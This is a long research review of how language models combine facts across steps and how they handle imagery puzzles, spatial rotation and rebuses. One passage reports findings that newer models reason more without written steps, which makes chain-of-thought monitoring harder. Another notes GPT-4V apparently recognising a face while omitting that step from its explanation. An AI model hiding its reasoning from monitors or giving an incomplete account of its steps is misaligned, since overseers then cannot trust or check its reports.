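Here e(x) is the embedding of the input, u(y) is the list for the answer, and t is the same for every example in the task. If films and birth years line up like this, the model can get from a film to its director's birth year by adding t, without identifying the director. They may line up because a film's era already narrows down when its director was born, though Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test this.

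For each task, they used 100 examples to find the best t, then measured how well it predicted the remaining examples. The better this single shift predicted them, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer. This relationship accounted for about two thirds of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65) and was about as strong on average in the other models they tried. With the second decoding method, r² fell to 0.30.

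These are correlations across a dozen tasks. The researchers didn't change the geometry to see whether the model switched methods, so something else could cause both the geometry and the choice of method, such as how often the training text mentions a film and a birth year together.

The same model answers questions of the same form in two ways, directly or through an intermediate answer, and both work. So even for one small model, there is no single answer to whether it composes. The direct route is also hard to distinguish from retrieval, since it amounts to a learned link between the question and the answer. A model could use such a link for a familiar type of riddle and an intermediate answer for a less familiar one, and we couldn't tell from its answers which it had used.

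### When the final answer appears first

If a model takes the steps in order, Texas should appear in an earlier layer than Austin. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with questions that chain two, three or four real facts. They used two open models, the older GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

To read an activation, the researchers copied it into a different prompt and looked at what the model wrote there. They repeated this for each layer and recorded the earliest layer that produced each answer in the chain. For two-step questions in Llama 3, the intermediate answer appeared before the final one, as expected. On average, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 4.6, at the end of the name the question starts from, and the final answer first appeared at layer 10.1, at the end of the question.

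For four-step questions, the order reversed. The final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer, which appeared at layer 5.6. GPT-J's unfiltered averages for four-step questions didn't show this reversal, but the model got only 42 of them right.

Liu and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that the early feed-forward layers recall many related facts at several positions at once, and attention in later layers picks out what the question needs. For example, an invented question might ask which continent contains the capital of the country where a certain novelist was born. The model could favour "Europe" before it has identified the novelist, because there are few continents and most of the novels it has read about may come from Europe. In their interventions, this kind of early recall, which they compare to intuition, influenced the final choice, with a larger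 effect in the weaker model and on longer questions.

This account is much like parallel weighing, since many associations become active together and the model selects among them. It would also explain why, in some earlier experiments that Liu and colleagues discuss, models still answered certain questions after researchers removed the first fact in the chain.

But the decoding method could itself produce the intermediate step, because the model keeps processing an activation after the researchers copy it into the new prompt. The model could work out "Texas" there from an activation that contained only "Dallas". Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy responses, which helps with accidental answers but not with this problem. So I put more weight on the interventions than on the exact layer numbers.

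The same data give another measure of the compositionality gap. When Llama 3 answered correctly about each fact separately, it also correctly answered 59% of the two-step questions and 41% of those with three or four steps. For GPT-J, the figures were 44% for two steps, 27% for three and 19% for four.

### Why two known facts may not combine

When a model fails a question about real facts, it is hard to tell why, because nobody knows which of those facts appeared together in its training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues avoided this problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a birthday, a university and four other attributes, plus a closest friend and an enemy. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on short biographies of these people, then asked questions such as when someone's closest friend was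 born.

After ordinary training, the models correctly answered about 97% of the single-fact questions and almost none of the two-step ones. Increasing their size from 124 million to 774 million weights made no difference.

The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-step questions rose to 76% for people who had appeared in such text, even though the model hadn't practised answering two-step questions about them. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% to 2% in every format. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about that level for both groups.

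Even the 76% seems to reflect associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts, as Karmim and colleagues conclude. The text that helped left out the friend's name, which would let the model store "the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend" as a single fact about Zinedine. Text that combined two facts but named the friend didn't help on its own.

Why doesn't knowing both facts suffice? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside an eight-layer model that they had trained on made-up symbols. It learned every single fact, but it practised combining only some of them. Then it faced new two-step questions:

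| Dallas to Texas | Texas to Austin | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | Learns to answer them |
| Learned only as a single fact | Practised in combinations | Learns to answer them, but later in training |
| Practised in combinations | Learned only as a single fact | Fails |
| Learned only as a single fact | Learned only as a single fact | Fails |

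(The model's facts were symbols. The cities are there to make the pattern easier to follow.)

The model's errors came at the step from Texas to Austin. The researchers found that even on questions the model got wrong, the lower layers had worked out the intermediate answer correctly by layer 5, but the upper layers then failed to use it.

Their explanation is that the model stores a single fact in layers that are too early for a second step to use. When it learns that the capital of Texas is Austin, "Texas" is available at the first layer, so the lower layers look up Austin and the upper layers only turn it into an output word. In the question about Dallas, "Texas" becomes available only after those lower layers. The upper layers would then have to look up the capital of Texas, but training never required them to store that fact.

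Two results support this. For single facts, one linear formula converted the activations at layer 5 into those at the last layer almost perfectly, as expected if the remaining layers only had to produce the word. The formula worked much less well for two-step questions. The researchers also trained the upper layers on the missing single facts, presented as activations instead of words. The model's accuracy on the two-step questions it had been failing rose substantially, even though it saw no additional two-step questions during this training.

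Another remedy, called a looped transformer, was to run the same layers twice, so that an intermediate answer from the first round could go through the lower layers in the second. Written reasoning avoids the problem in a similar way, because once a model writes "Texas", it processes the word again from the first layer.

Looping doesn't always help, however. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used two invented worlds with no entities in common. Their models learned the facts of both worlds but were trained to combine facts from only one. On two-step questions about the other world, a standard transformer and a plain looped one never got more than 1.2% right. Zhang and Chen suggest that looped models need far more two-step training examples per fact than theirs received.

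They then built looped models that turn the intermediate answer back into a word's embedding between the two rounds. This is close to writing "Texas" and reading it back, except that the word never appears in the output. When trained only on the final answer, two of the three versions answered almost every question about the other world. With ordinary training, where the model has to predict every token, the best version reached an average peak of 78% and then got worse. It still recalled both facts as its accuracy fell, so it was losing the ability to use the intermediate answer. A model can therefore learn a general method for combining facts and then lose it as training continues.

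*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with these negative results. Yao and colleagues trained small models to answer new questions with two, three and four steps almost perfectly. Using probes, they found the intermediate answers in order from lower to higher layers, as the composition account predicts. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues tested facts that had never appeared in any combination during training. Yao and colleagues chose their training questions at random, so nearly every fact would have appeared in some combination, and only the particular combinations they tested were new.

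Even so, the models needed a lot of practice. With 20 possible relations at each step, such as "teacher of", there are 400 two-step chains from each starting point, 8,000 three-step chains and 160,000 four-step chains. In the larger of two datasets, 20,000 practice questions were enough for two steps, while three steps took 200,000 and four took 2 million. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were also enough for four steps. The amount of practice needed therefore depended mainly on the number of possible chains rather than their length. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound which suggests that a model working this way needs more layers as the number of steps grows.

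### Does this apply to the strongest models?

Most of these experiments used tiny models and invented facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, comes closer to normal training. He trained 64 models, each with up to 8 billion weights, from scratch on one to two trillion tokens, mostly of filtered web text. He then tested them on a very simple two-step problem. The prompt gives three people's years of birth, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three other people who were born in the same years. The model has to complete a sentence about when one of those others, such as Bob, was born.

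Both facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember anything from training. There are three years to choose from, so guessing is right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. No model reliably did better than guessing. These were base models, with no chat or reasoning training, and Allen-Zhu thinks larger ones may well learn the skill.

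Results from the newest models suggest that he is right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. One reason is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

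Models seem to get better at reasoning without written steps partly because they get better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better this way when their perplexity before fine-tuning is lower. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next token. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI also found that some changes to the architecture help. Draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If the report is right, one of the strongest current models has the looping that helped some of the small models combine facts, so it may be a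 poor guide to what a standard transformer can do.

The small models couldn't work out Bob's year of birth from two sentences, so their very low scores probably don't carry over to a model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without writing down the steps.

The reason for the failures may carry over better, since an intermediate answer that appears in a late layer is a problem for any transformer without a loop. A larger model has more layers, and its training data probably includes many texts that combine the facts people usually ask about. That should help much more with Dallas than with two obscure facts that each appeared once, in separate documents. Karmim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which models failed to combine facts learned from separate documents. AISI's results don't settle whether the newest models can combine such facts, because a mathematics problem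 contains most of the information needed to solve it.

They also don't show how GPT-6 Astra reaches its answers. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes probably involves many steps that depend on each other, and it would be surprising if direct links from question to answer could replace all of them. But the film questions are a reason not to assume that a model takes the steps a person would take.

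### What a riddle asks for beyond two steps

The phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas" specifies two steps: find the state, then find its capital. Riddles seldom specify their steps. The cowboy riddle doesn't indicate that the solver should treat "Friday" as a name, and someone who thinks of doing so has almost solved it.

Cryptic clues show the difference more clearly. In "Note invested in aluminium raised capital", the solver puts MI inside AL and reverses the result:

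reverse(insert(MI, AL)) = LIMA

Written like this, it is a composition much like Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks. In one of those, the model had to drop the last letter of a word and spell the rest backwards, and their small Llama model got too few right to analyse. But the clue uses "invested in" to mean "insert" and "raised" to mean "reverse", so the solver has to recognise these as instructions, and also choose MI over the other notes.

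Yao and colleagues' numbers give a rough idea of how much harder this could be. With 20 possible operations at each step, an ordinary two-step question specifies one of 400 possible chains. A solver who must also find the operations starts with all 400, or 8,000 for three steps. A model might narrow these down by weighing many at once or trying them in written reasoning, but composition alone doesn't explain how it would choose.

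One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's control experiments suggests that finding the steps is a separate difficulty from carrying them out. In their usual prompts, the model had to infer the task from ten solved examples. When they added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the compositionality gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it. Part of the original gap must have come from models that could carry out the steps but hadn't worked out what they were. Riddles provide even less help, since they come without solved examples of the same trick.

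The umbrella puzzle falls between the Dallas question and the cowboy riddle. Its instructions are to turn the D and attach the J at a given spot. But the intermediate result is a shape instead of a word, and the puzzle includes no instruction for recognizing the finished figure as an umbrella.

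## How can a model answer a puzzle that asks it to imagine a shape?

After turning the D, a solver can keep track of the result as a picture or as a description, such as "flat side down, curve on top". Psychologists invented the umbrella puzzle to provide evidence in an existing argument about whether people use pictures or descriptions.

### Why the umbrella counted as evidence for mental pictures

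In 1985, the psychologists Chambers and Reisberg showed people drawings with two interpretations, such as a figure that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. They took the drawing away and asked people to find the other interpretation in their mental image. Nobody could, but people did find it after they drew the figure from memory and looked at their own drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image contains only the interpretation the person first gave it.

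Finke and colleagues designed their puzzles to refute this. Someone who imagines a D and a J has no reason to expect an umbrella, so they have to discover it in the combined shape. Twelve students heard six sequences of instructions, guessed the final object after each step, and drew what they had imagined. Nobody guessed the umbrella before adding the J. The drawings showed that 11 of the students had followed the instructions correctly, and 10 of those had recognised the umbrella in their mental image.

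The umbrella was an easy case. Across all six sequences, students who imagined the right shape named the intended object 48% of the time, and none of them recognised the clock face or the yield sign.

Finke and colleagues argued that a mental image must preserve the geometry of what it shows. Knowing the shape of the letter D helps someone find an umbrella, while knowing that D is the fourth letter of the alphabet doesn't. They compared two machines that photograph a checkerboard and check whether the pieces form an X. One machine stores only the answer, while the other also keeps the photograph. Only the second machine can later check whether the pieces formed a tilted plus sign, and Finke and colleagues argued that people are like that machine.

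Success at such puzzles therefore came to count as evidence for picture-like mental images. But a machine could also preserve the geometry as a list of each piece's row and column, and check that list for a plus sign.

### How to find an umbrella without a picture

The best-known opponent of mental pictures was the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Mental imagery* (2002), he defended what he called the null hypothesis, that people use the same kind of representation when they imagine something as when they reason about anything else, and only the subject matter differs. In his view, the umbrella puzzle takes only "an elementary inference" from what umbrellas look like.

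He contrasted it with experiments by Peter Slezak, who had people memorise unfamiliar shapes and imagine them turned by 90 degrees. None of them could tell what the turned shapes looked like, but they recognised the shapes when they drew them from memory and turned the drawings. If people could inspect a mental image as they inspect a drawing, they should have recognised the shapes without drawing them. Even so, Pylyshyn admitted that he didn't fully believe the null hypothesis. He complained that nobody had clearly explained how images differ from other thoughts.

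Here is how the inference might go for the umbrella. This is a reconstruction, and nobody has observed these steps inside a model.

1. A capital D has a straight stroke on the left and a curve on the right.
2. A quarter turn to the left moves the right side to the top and the left side to the bottom. The curve is now on top, and the straight stroke runs along the bottom.
3. A capital J is a vertical stroke with a hook at its lower end. Its top now touches the middle of the D's straight stroke.
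4. The whole figure is a dome with a flat underside, a stem below its centre and a hook at the end of the stem.
5. A dome on a stem could be a mushroom or an umbrella, but the hook fits only the umbrella.

Coordinates would make the description more exact. Suppose the D's straight stroke runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2) and its curve reaches furthest right at (1, 1). A quarter turn to the left sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The stroke now runs from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), and the furthest point of the curve is at (−1, 1), directly above the middle of the stroke. The J attaches at that midpoint, (−1, 0). These numbers contain the geometry that Finke and colleagues thought an image must preserve, even though they are not a picture.

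The first four steps are an example of composition. The fifth is different because no rule leads from "dome, stem, hook" to "umbrella". A model might make that last step by weighing evidence in parallel.

### People who report no mental images

Some people report that they can't form mental images, a condition called aphantasia. Most of the surveys collected in *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) found that it affects fewer than 1% of people by the strictest questionnaire criterion and about 4% by a looser one. If the umbrella puzzle required a mental picture, these people should fail to solve it.

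Many people with aphantasia do well on related tasks. Jin and colleagues found several studies in which they were worse than normal at imagining what objects look like, but normal or better at imagining where things are and how they move. Other studies found problems with both. So people may have separate abilities for imagining appearance and spatial layout, and the umbrella puzzle relies heavily on layout.

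One patient shows how two people can reach the same answers by different methods. The lecture *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a man called MX who suddenly became unable to imagine his wife's face. On a test that involved comparing drawings of objects at different angles, other men his age took longer as the angle between the objects grew, as if they were turning one of them in their minds. MX was just as accurate, but his times barely changed between 40 and 160 degrees. He said he compared the angles in the drawings.

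This evidence doesn't settle the debate, because people with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* discusses this possibility in connection with an experiment in which people with aphantasia judged imagined objects and faces as accurately as other people but more slowly.

### Sixty puzzles for people and models

Language models offer another way to test whether the task needs pictures, since they read the puzzle and answer it in text. McCarty and Morales took the 12 sequences from the second and third experiments by Finke and colleagues and wrote 48 new ones with two to four steps. In one of the new puzzles, the solver builds a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D.

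One hundred people each solved 15 of the 60 puzzles. They listened to recorded instructions, which they could replay, and were not allowed to draw. Some puzzles have several good answers, so another 376 people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the finished shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to answers that only repeated the letters, such as "bd", so McCarty and Morales averaged the raters' scores with their own.

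| Solver | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3, high reasoning | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating pictures | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (open, trained on text and images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (open, trained on text) | 1.58 |

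Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average. McCarty and Morales say o3 did too, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to correct for multiple comparisons. The models also had some advantage because they could write down each intermediate shape and reread it, while people had to remember it.

The models probably didn't get these scores by recalling exact answers. The 48 new puzzles had never been published, and no model solved all 12 of the old ones, which could have been in its training data. But a model could still get some answers by loosely associating the letters with the object, without working out where the parts go.

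McCarty and Morales report in their 2026 follow-up that people and models made radically different errors on many of the puzzles, even though their average scores were similar. Different models tended to agree with each other more than different people did. On some puzzles, a solver who got the proportions wrong could misidentify the result, for example by mistaking a balloon with a string and a bow for a stick figure. If people and models used the same steps on the same kind of representation, their mistakes should be more alike.

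The human results also don't fit the simple theory that people solve these puzzles by picturing the shapes. Among the 100 people, how vivid they said their mental images were was not significantly linked to how well they scored. The only person who reported no images came fifth, and four of the seven who reported the most vivid images scored in the bottom quarter.

### Three explanations

McCarty and Morales consider three ways in which a model might solve these puzzles.

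In the first, the model uses only descriptions learned from text. People have written a great deal about the shapes of letters and objects, so this may be enough. A high score from a model never trained on images would be the clearest evidence, but Qwen 3, which had no such training, scored only a little above the minimum of 1. This doesn't show that text is insufficient, because Qwen 3 may be a weaker model in other ways. No open model in the study reached the human average, and McCarty and Morales couldn't tell why.

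In the second, the model still uses descriptions, but training on images has improved them. Few people write down how wide a J is compared with a D, but a model could learn this from pictures and store it in the same form as what it learns from text. Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, scored higher than Qwen 3, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The leading companies don't publish enough about their training to allow a better comparison.

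Research on the internals of Claude models fits this explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes early experiments with faces drawn in typed characters and in SVG, a code that describes a drawing by its shapes and coordinates. A feature that responded to the word "eye" in several languages also responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing. Suppressing a "smile" feature made the model draw a frown. So the same feature can represent part of a face in both text and drawings.

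These experiments are weaker evidence about the umbrella puzzle because they found features for what a part is, such as an eye, while the puzzle also requires the model to keep track of where each part is. The experiments also supplied the drawings as text. Anthropic leaves open how far a model "pictures" an image before drawing it.

The third explanation is that the model has something like a picture, in which the numbers are arranged in the same way as the parts. The evidence against this comes from a version of the test in which models generated an image at each step and used it to answer. Using the images lowered o3's score from 3.13 to 2.77 and made no significant difference to the scores of GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. McCarty and Morales also point out that image generators often make mistakes when they combine parts.

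But this experiment tested the pictures the models could produce, not the models' internal representations. A person who draws badly may still have a clear mental image, and looking at a bad drawing could make their answer worse. McCarty and Morales didn't examine any model's activations, so their results make the third explanation less likely without ruling it out.

A model could also use something between a description and a picture, representing where the parts of a shape are but not what they look like, much as some people with aphantasia seem to. Earlier research found that models trained only on text can learn internal representations that match a spatial layout.

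### Does the benefit of written reasoning show that models think in words?

GPT-5's score rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from 2.04 to 3.35, although the gain from medium to high effort was not statistically significant. McCarty and Morales take such results as evidence that language affects performance and may be sufficient for the task. The results do not establish that the model represents the shapes in words.

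A model with picture-like activations should also benefit from writing more, because its words can carry results from one forward pass to the next. Suppose the model turned the D by changing a spatial map in its activations, and wrote "the flat side is now at the bottom" only to record the result. Those words would help it rebuild the map on the next pass and add the J.

All three explanations therefore predict that more reasoning helps, so we can't use the improvement to tell which is right. The improvement does suggest that GPT-5 usually couldn't solve these puzzles in a few forward passes.

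Studying the content of the reasoning would be more informative than studying its length. If the model relies on the words it writes to solve the puzzle, replacing them with the same amount of irrelevant text should remove most of the benefit, and changing "flat side down" to "flat side up" should lead it to a different object. McCarty and Morales changed only the effort setting, which doesn't separate the effect of what the model writes from the effect of how much it computes.

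### The same problem as a picture and as numbers

A comparison in *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models can solve spatial problems from descriptions. The paper tested models on five kinds of visual puzzle, each with five levels of difficulty. In one, Rush Hour, the solver moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. The cars stand at odd angles, so a simple grid can't describe their positions.

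Models did badly when they saw the car park as a picture. At the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance, while five PhD students, two of whom co-wrote the study, solved more than 60% of the puzzles. The researchers then replaced the picture with text that gave the size of the car park and the position, size and direction of every car. With the text, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as the students had with the pictures.

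So these models could plan the moves and work out whether cars would collide, as long as they had the geometry in numbers. The umbrella puzzle describes its geometry in words, so a model could plausibly solve it from the description. But being able to reason from given coordinates doesn't prove that a model uses coordinates when the puzzle includes none.

Extra reasoning didn't help with the pictures. GPT-5.1 used about 13 times as many tokens at its high setting, yet its accuracy on Rush Hour barely changed. One explanation for the contrast with the letter puzzles is that longer reasoning can combine spatial facts the model already has but can't correct those the model misread from the image.

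Some models can produce images while reasoning, but on Rush Hour they generally did no better than related models that wrote only text. Zeller and colleagues then gave them a correct picture of each step, which helped a lot on a puzzle about choosing pieces to fill an outline. On two folding puzzles, the pictures raised them only to the level of the text-only models.

The researchers also compared the moves a model wrote in text with the moves in the images it generated. Even at the easiest level, when a model solved a puzzle, it did so in only one of the two forms about half the time. If a single mental picture guided both forms, the text and image moves should have succeeded or failed together much more often.

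### Turning solid objects

Three-dimensional rotation is harder to handle with a short description, because turning an object can hide some parts and reveal others. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) used 40 problems that each show a stack of cubes and three other stacks. Two of the three are the original seen from another angle, and the solver has to find the odd one out. People score about 79%. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, while guessing would give 33%.

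Hayashi and Hirata then gave the model a program that stored each object and could turn it. The model could, for example, turn an object 30 degrees to the left, get the new view and turn it again. It no longer had to imagine anything, but it still scored only 50% to 62.5% over ten runs. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 45% to 52% with a prompt that the researchers had tuned for GPT-5.2.

The difficulty seems to be understanding how one view relates to another. When the program could reset matching objects to the same view, GPT-5.2 scored up to 97.5%. But when it saw an object before and after a turn of 15 degrees, it correctly named the direction of the turn in only one of six cases. In the main test, it tended to describe the objects in words, for instance as a flat square of four cubes with a fifth attached, instead of turning them until they matched. It seems to rely on these descriptions and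 fail because they are unreliable.

VGGT, a transformer trained to work out camera positions from images, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of views, while GPT-5.2 with the rotation program found it for 14. The transformer design therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Hayashi and Hirata suggest that general-purpose models lack the right training.

These failures all involve pictures that the model has to interpret, so they don't show that models would fail at rotation described in words. The models tested also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since. But in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception still caused most of the wrong answers on their easy questions. For the letter puzzles, a high score from a newer model would be most informative if it had been trained on text alone, because it couldn't have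 learned from pictures what an umbrella looks like.

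## What changes when the puzzle itself is a picture?

The umbrella puzzle describes a shape in words, whereas a rebus is a picture that the solver has to turn into words. One well-known rebus shows "head" written above "heels", for "head over heels". A model that gets a rebus wrong may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly but failed to work out the phrase.

Solving the rebus can be split into four stages, each of which can go wrong in its own way. A model may not go through them in this order, or at all. The wrong answers in the table are invented.

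| Stage | What the solver has to do | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the parts | Read both words and register which is on top | "Head over wheels" |
| Noticing that position carries meaning | Treat "above" as part of the phrase | "Head and heels" |
| Recalling a phrase | Find a familiar phrase with these parts | "Head above heels" |
| Checking | Compare the phrase with everything in the picture | "Head above water" |

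A wrong answer rarely shows for certain which stage failed. A model might answer "head above water" because it failed to check its answer or because it failed to read the lower word. A right answer is even weaker evidence of how the model solved the puzzle. Few common phrases contain both "head" and "heels", so a model could ignore the positions of the words and still answer "head over heels". Swapping the two words would expose this, because a model that ignored position would give the same answer.

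### Which stage do models fail at?

Models' first scores on picture puzzles were low. *REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 333 original rebuses. The best model in the initial tests, OpenAI's GPT-4V, solved 24%, and GPT-4o solved 42% a few months later. People who could search the internet solved 82%.

Those models are long out of date, but one of GPT-4V's correct answers is still instructive. The picture showed the actress Sharon Stone and the text "-6.35kg". That weight is one stone in British units, and removing "Stone" from her name leaves Sharon, a town in Massachusetts. GPT-4V declined to identify the woman, then suggested assuming she had a common name "such as Sharon". It had almost certainly recognised her, but it left that key step out of its explanation.

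*Puzzled by Puzzles* (Lee, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares types of cue by labelling 432 rebuses with the skills each one requires. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each solved about 55%, compared with 81% for expert human solvers and 22% to 45% for non-experts. By a stricter standard that required matching text, o3 solved 78% of the rebuses that involve quantities and 71% of those with turned text. It solved 51% of those that depend on position, such as "head over heels", and only about a third of those that involve visual metaphors or something missing. Most of these groups have only 12 to 23 puzzles, but the position group has 97.

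Lee and colleagues replaced each picture with a detailed caption to test how much of the models' difficulty came from misreading the pictures. Scores fell from 56% to 48% for o4-mini and from 27% to 22% for GPT-4o. If misreading had been the main problem, good captions should have raised the scores. With only captions, the models could still solve most of what they usually solved, but the captions didn't help them solve the rest.

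A caption can be accurate but useless for solving the puzzle. For example, "The words 'head' and 'heels' in black capitals" doesn't mention that "head" is above "heels", which is the clue to "head over heels". In *COLUMBUS*, Kraaijveld, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that models did better with descriptions written by people, and that the models' own descriptions were not at the right level of abstraction. Each puzzle came with four possible answers, so the models didn't have to recall a phrase unaided. The human descriptions therefore probably helped them see the parts of the puzzle or notice which details were clues.

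But when Lee and colleagues told the models which skills a puzzle required, o4-mini gained less than two points. The two results are compatible because "this puzzle needs spatial reasoning" is much less specific than "the word 'head' is directly above the word 'heels'". Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can often identify the kind of reasoning a rebus needs but can't carry it out.

Missing things are especially hard to notice. One rebus shows the numbers 0, 2 and 3 beside the word "BLAME", and the answer is "no one to blame". To notice that the 1 is missing, the solver has to compare the numbers shown with the sequence they expected. *Reasoning Riddles* (Movva, 2025) tested o3 and two Claude models on 221 rebuses. The models solved 23% of the rebuses based on absence, compared with 73% of those based on spatial arrangement.

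Movva also found that accuracy fell as a rebus combined more types of clue, from 70% with one type to 53% with two and 42% with three. Errors on individual types of clue could explain this fall without any special problem in combining them, though Movva takes it as a sign that models have a basic difficulty in coordinating several skills. If a model handled each type of clue correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 49% (0.7²) of the puzzles with two types and 34% (0.7³) of those with three, slightly fewer than the models actually solved.

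### Why scores below 10% don't describe the best models

*Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (Kasaei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest recent scores, on a new set of 1,164 rebuses called RebusBench. The best of nine models gave the exact answer for 8% of them. A more lenient judge rated how close each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model averaged above 0.18. Kasaei and colleagues conclude that current models lack the reasoning needed to connect the contents of an image with prior knowledge.

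RebusBench tested only open models with at most 32 billion weights. Some of its rebuses came from ESL Vault, the same website that Lee and colleagues used. The small model Qwen2.5-VL 7B matched 3% of the answers in Lee and colleagues' set and 5% to 6% in RebusBench, so the two sets seem about equally hard for it. On Lee and colleagues' set, o3 matched 55% by the same kind of strict comparison, so the low scores in RebusBench don't apply to language models in general. Part of o3's advantage could come from having memorized answers, since the puzzles and their answers are online.

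*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in November 2026. The researchers collected 300 Chinese and 100 English rebuses and removed many that were too easy. Scores ranged from 14% for MiniMax M3 to 57% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 28% and GPT-5.6 Sol 20%. These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because most of the puzzles depend on Chinese characters and sounds. The researchers also counted missing answers as wrong. Doubao 2.1 Pro scored 41% overall but 86% on the puzzles for which they could compare its first and final answers, so unfinished answers may partly explain its low overall score.

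The study's findings about how models check their guesses are more useful. Guo and colleagues divided the models' written reasoning into steps and recorded the current guess, the clues used and any conflict between them. When a model came across a better interpretation, it failed to keep it in 8% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When it noticed that its guess conflicted with the picture, it made no effective correction in 33% to 67% of cases. However, language models helped label the steps. The recorded reasoning of the two OpenAI models also averaged only about 100 to 150 characters per puzzle, which probably omits most of their work.

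None of these studies included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models, so they don't measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 solve rebuses. Other picture tests have included those models.

### Solving a picture puzzle without the picture

Sharma and colleagues tested two newer models on 100 picture puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange. They ran each puzzle with and without its picture.

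| Model | With the picture | Without it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.5% | 28.1% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 24 |

(The losses use only the puzzles that a model completed both ways, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the columns.)

The large drops show that the models get useful information from the pictures. But they still solved about 30% of the puzzles without the pictures, and they probably weren't recalling answers from training. Without pictures, GPT-6.1 solved 32% of the 20 puzzles posted after its training ended and 26% of the 49 posted in 2020 or earlier. If it had been recalling answers, it should have done better on the older puzzles.

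The text of many puzzles probably contains enough information to solve them. A geometry question may describe its figure in words, and Opus 5.5 solved 64% of the geometry puzzles with or without the picture. Nineteen of the puzzles came with hints. Sharma and colleagues also replaced each picture in the text with a placeholder that included its alternative text, a short label attached to the image, and some of those labels may have described what the picture showed. On pattern-finding puzzles, however, both models gained 67 points from the picture.

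Any score on picture puzzles may partly reflect answers the model got from the accompanying text. If a model always used the text when it could, as many as 44% of GPT-6.1's correct answers with pictures, and 58% of Opus 5.5's, could have come from the text. A rebus with no accompanying text mostly avoids this problem, but the prompt can still give hints. In *REBUS*, the prompt named the category, such as "Towns in MA", which narrows down the answers even without the picture.

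A model given both text and a picture may also rely too much on the text. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) tested whether models could match assembly diagrams with video. Adding text made them worse at this, and in three of the four models, the diagram then had less influence on the activations that determined the answer.

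### Seeing an illusion that isn't there

A picture's resemblance to a famous one can also mislead a model. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look different because of the arrowheads at their ends. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew a version in which one line really is much longer, then asked models which was longer. He did the same with nine other illusions, for example turning the duck-rabbit drawing into an ordinary duck. He calls these pictures "illusion-illusions" because their only deceptive feature is their resemblance to an illusion.

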